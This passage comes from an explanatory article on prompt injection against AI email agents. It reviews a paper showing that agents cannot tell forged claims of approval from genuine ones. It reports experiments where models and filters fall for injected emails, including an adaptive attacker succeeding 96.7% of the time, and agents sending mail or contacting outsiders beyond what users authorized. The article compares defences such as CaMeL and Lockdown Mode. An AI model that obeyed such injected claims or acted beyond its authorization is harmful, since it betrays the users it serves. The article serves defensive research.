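*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data solves only part of the problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The agent can correctly identify the email as coming from an outsider and still be unable to determine whether the approval is real. The agent should help if the approval is real, but otherwise the same email is an attack.

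Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base this on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is shared. For example, a patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. They apply the theory to an agent's actions. An attacker who gives false information about any of these points can make a wrong action look right.

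Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one the request is genuine, and in the other an attacker has faked it. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability *p* in both:

*chance that the attack succeeds = p*

*chance of refusing the genuine request = 1 − p*

When a malicious request looks identical to a genuine one, the agent's chance of granting the malicious request and its chance of refusing the genuine one add up to 100%. An agent that grants only 10% of such requests will refuse 90% of the genuine ones, and training cannot reduce both chances.

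The proof is sound but narrower than the title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist. Whether they exist depends on what the agent can check. If it can look up the approval in the company's expense system, the two situations no longer look the same. The argument would apply equally to a human assistant, who can't recognize a perfect forgery either but can telephone the head of department to check.

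Their experiments show that current agents are well short of even this limit. The experiments used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing. The filters received only the email and not the user's request, so a filter of this type can't detect a false claim of permission.

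Training Llama to resist prompt injection made it handle injections worse in two tests. In the first, the user had asked only for a summary, and the injected text claimed authority. Ordinary Llama sent an email in 54.0% of these cases, and Meta SecAlign, the trained version, did so in 88.2%. In the second, which used 4,300 more conventional injections, neither model sent anything, but Meta SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for ordinary Llama.

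A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the instructions in fewer than 1% of the original emails, but an automated attacker that kept revising the emails succeeded in 96.7% of cases. This attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, which a real attacker might have to guess. Its best emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

These results are alarming for agents that rely on the model's judgement, but they aren't evidence against CaMeL. The user in these tests had not authorized sending email, and a plan made from a request for a summary would have no step for sending it, however convincing the message was. The argument is much stronger against an agent with broad permission, such as one told to deal with whatever comes in, because the right action then depends on the content of the emails.

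Clearer instructions also help. In 100 further scenarios without an attacker, a colleague's email contained one request the agent was allowed to fulfil and one it wasn't, which involved someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrongly wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the figure fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. An attack would probably have succeeded more often than these ordinary emails did, but adding the sentence takes the user almost no effort.

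Xiang and colleagues offer the best reply from those who favour restrictions. They concede that fixed plans are too rigid for many real tasks, that some decisions need a model's judgement, and that others need a person's, because even a perfect model can't know what a particular user means by "urgent". But they think designers can choose what the judging model sees. If an agent proposes a change to its plan after reading an email, a separate model could review a short, structured description of the change without ever seeing the email itself. The attacker would then have far less room to influence the decision.

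They also reject perfect security as the goal. Human assistants fall for phishing too, but they rarely follow an absurd order from a stranger. A good design should block cheap attacks and force attackers to invest a lot in each success. That would deter criminals, who need to profit from their attacks, more than an intelligence service.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also recommend a separate layer of software that checks claims against reliable records. The remaining dispute is over how many everyday tasks depend on claims that are hard to check, and neither paper measures this.

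### Comparing the defences

The costs below come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences exactly.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost in usefulness | Works with no person present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only known senders | Email from strangers | Hijacked accounts of known senders | The agent ignores new contacts | Yes |
| Filters | Familiar kinds of injection | Adaptive attacks and false claims of permission | Varies; two filters left almost no *AgentDyn* tasks completed | Yes |
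| Training | Most fixed attacks and more of the adaptive ones than before | 13.3% of the most successful attacks on *SecPO* | Often small, but one trained model gave fewer warnings | Yes |
| CaMeL with its rules on | Actions outside the plan and data sent to the wrong people | False information within an allowed step | About half of the banking tasks | Partly, since it must stop or ask when a rule blocks a step |
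| Prudentia | Much the same as CaMeL | Hostile email that the user has vouched for | About 40% of tasks not completed without approval | Yes, for the other 60% |
| Rule of Two | The worst thefts and unwanted actions | False summaries and careless approvals | The agent gives up one of three abilities | Only if it gives one up |
| Lockdown Mode | Most ways of sending stolen data out | Wrong answers and leaks through permitted apps | No agent mode, Deep Research or live web pages | Yes, but it can do much less |

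A false summary gets past every design in the table that restricts actions or outward channels. For example, CaMeL would let its reader summarize the phishing email that Barracuda found and show the result to the user, as the plan requires. Only filters and training might stop the false summary. A product could also show the sender's address and the original text next to each summary, so that the user at least has a chance to notice that the summary is false.
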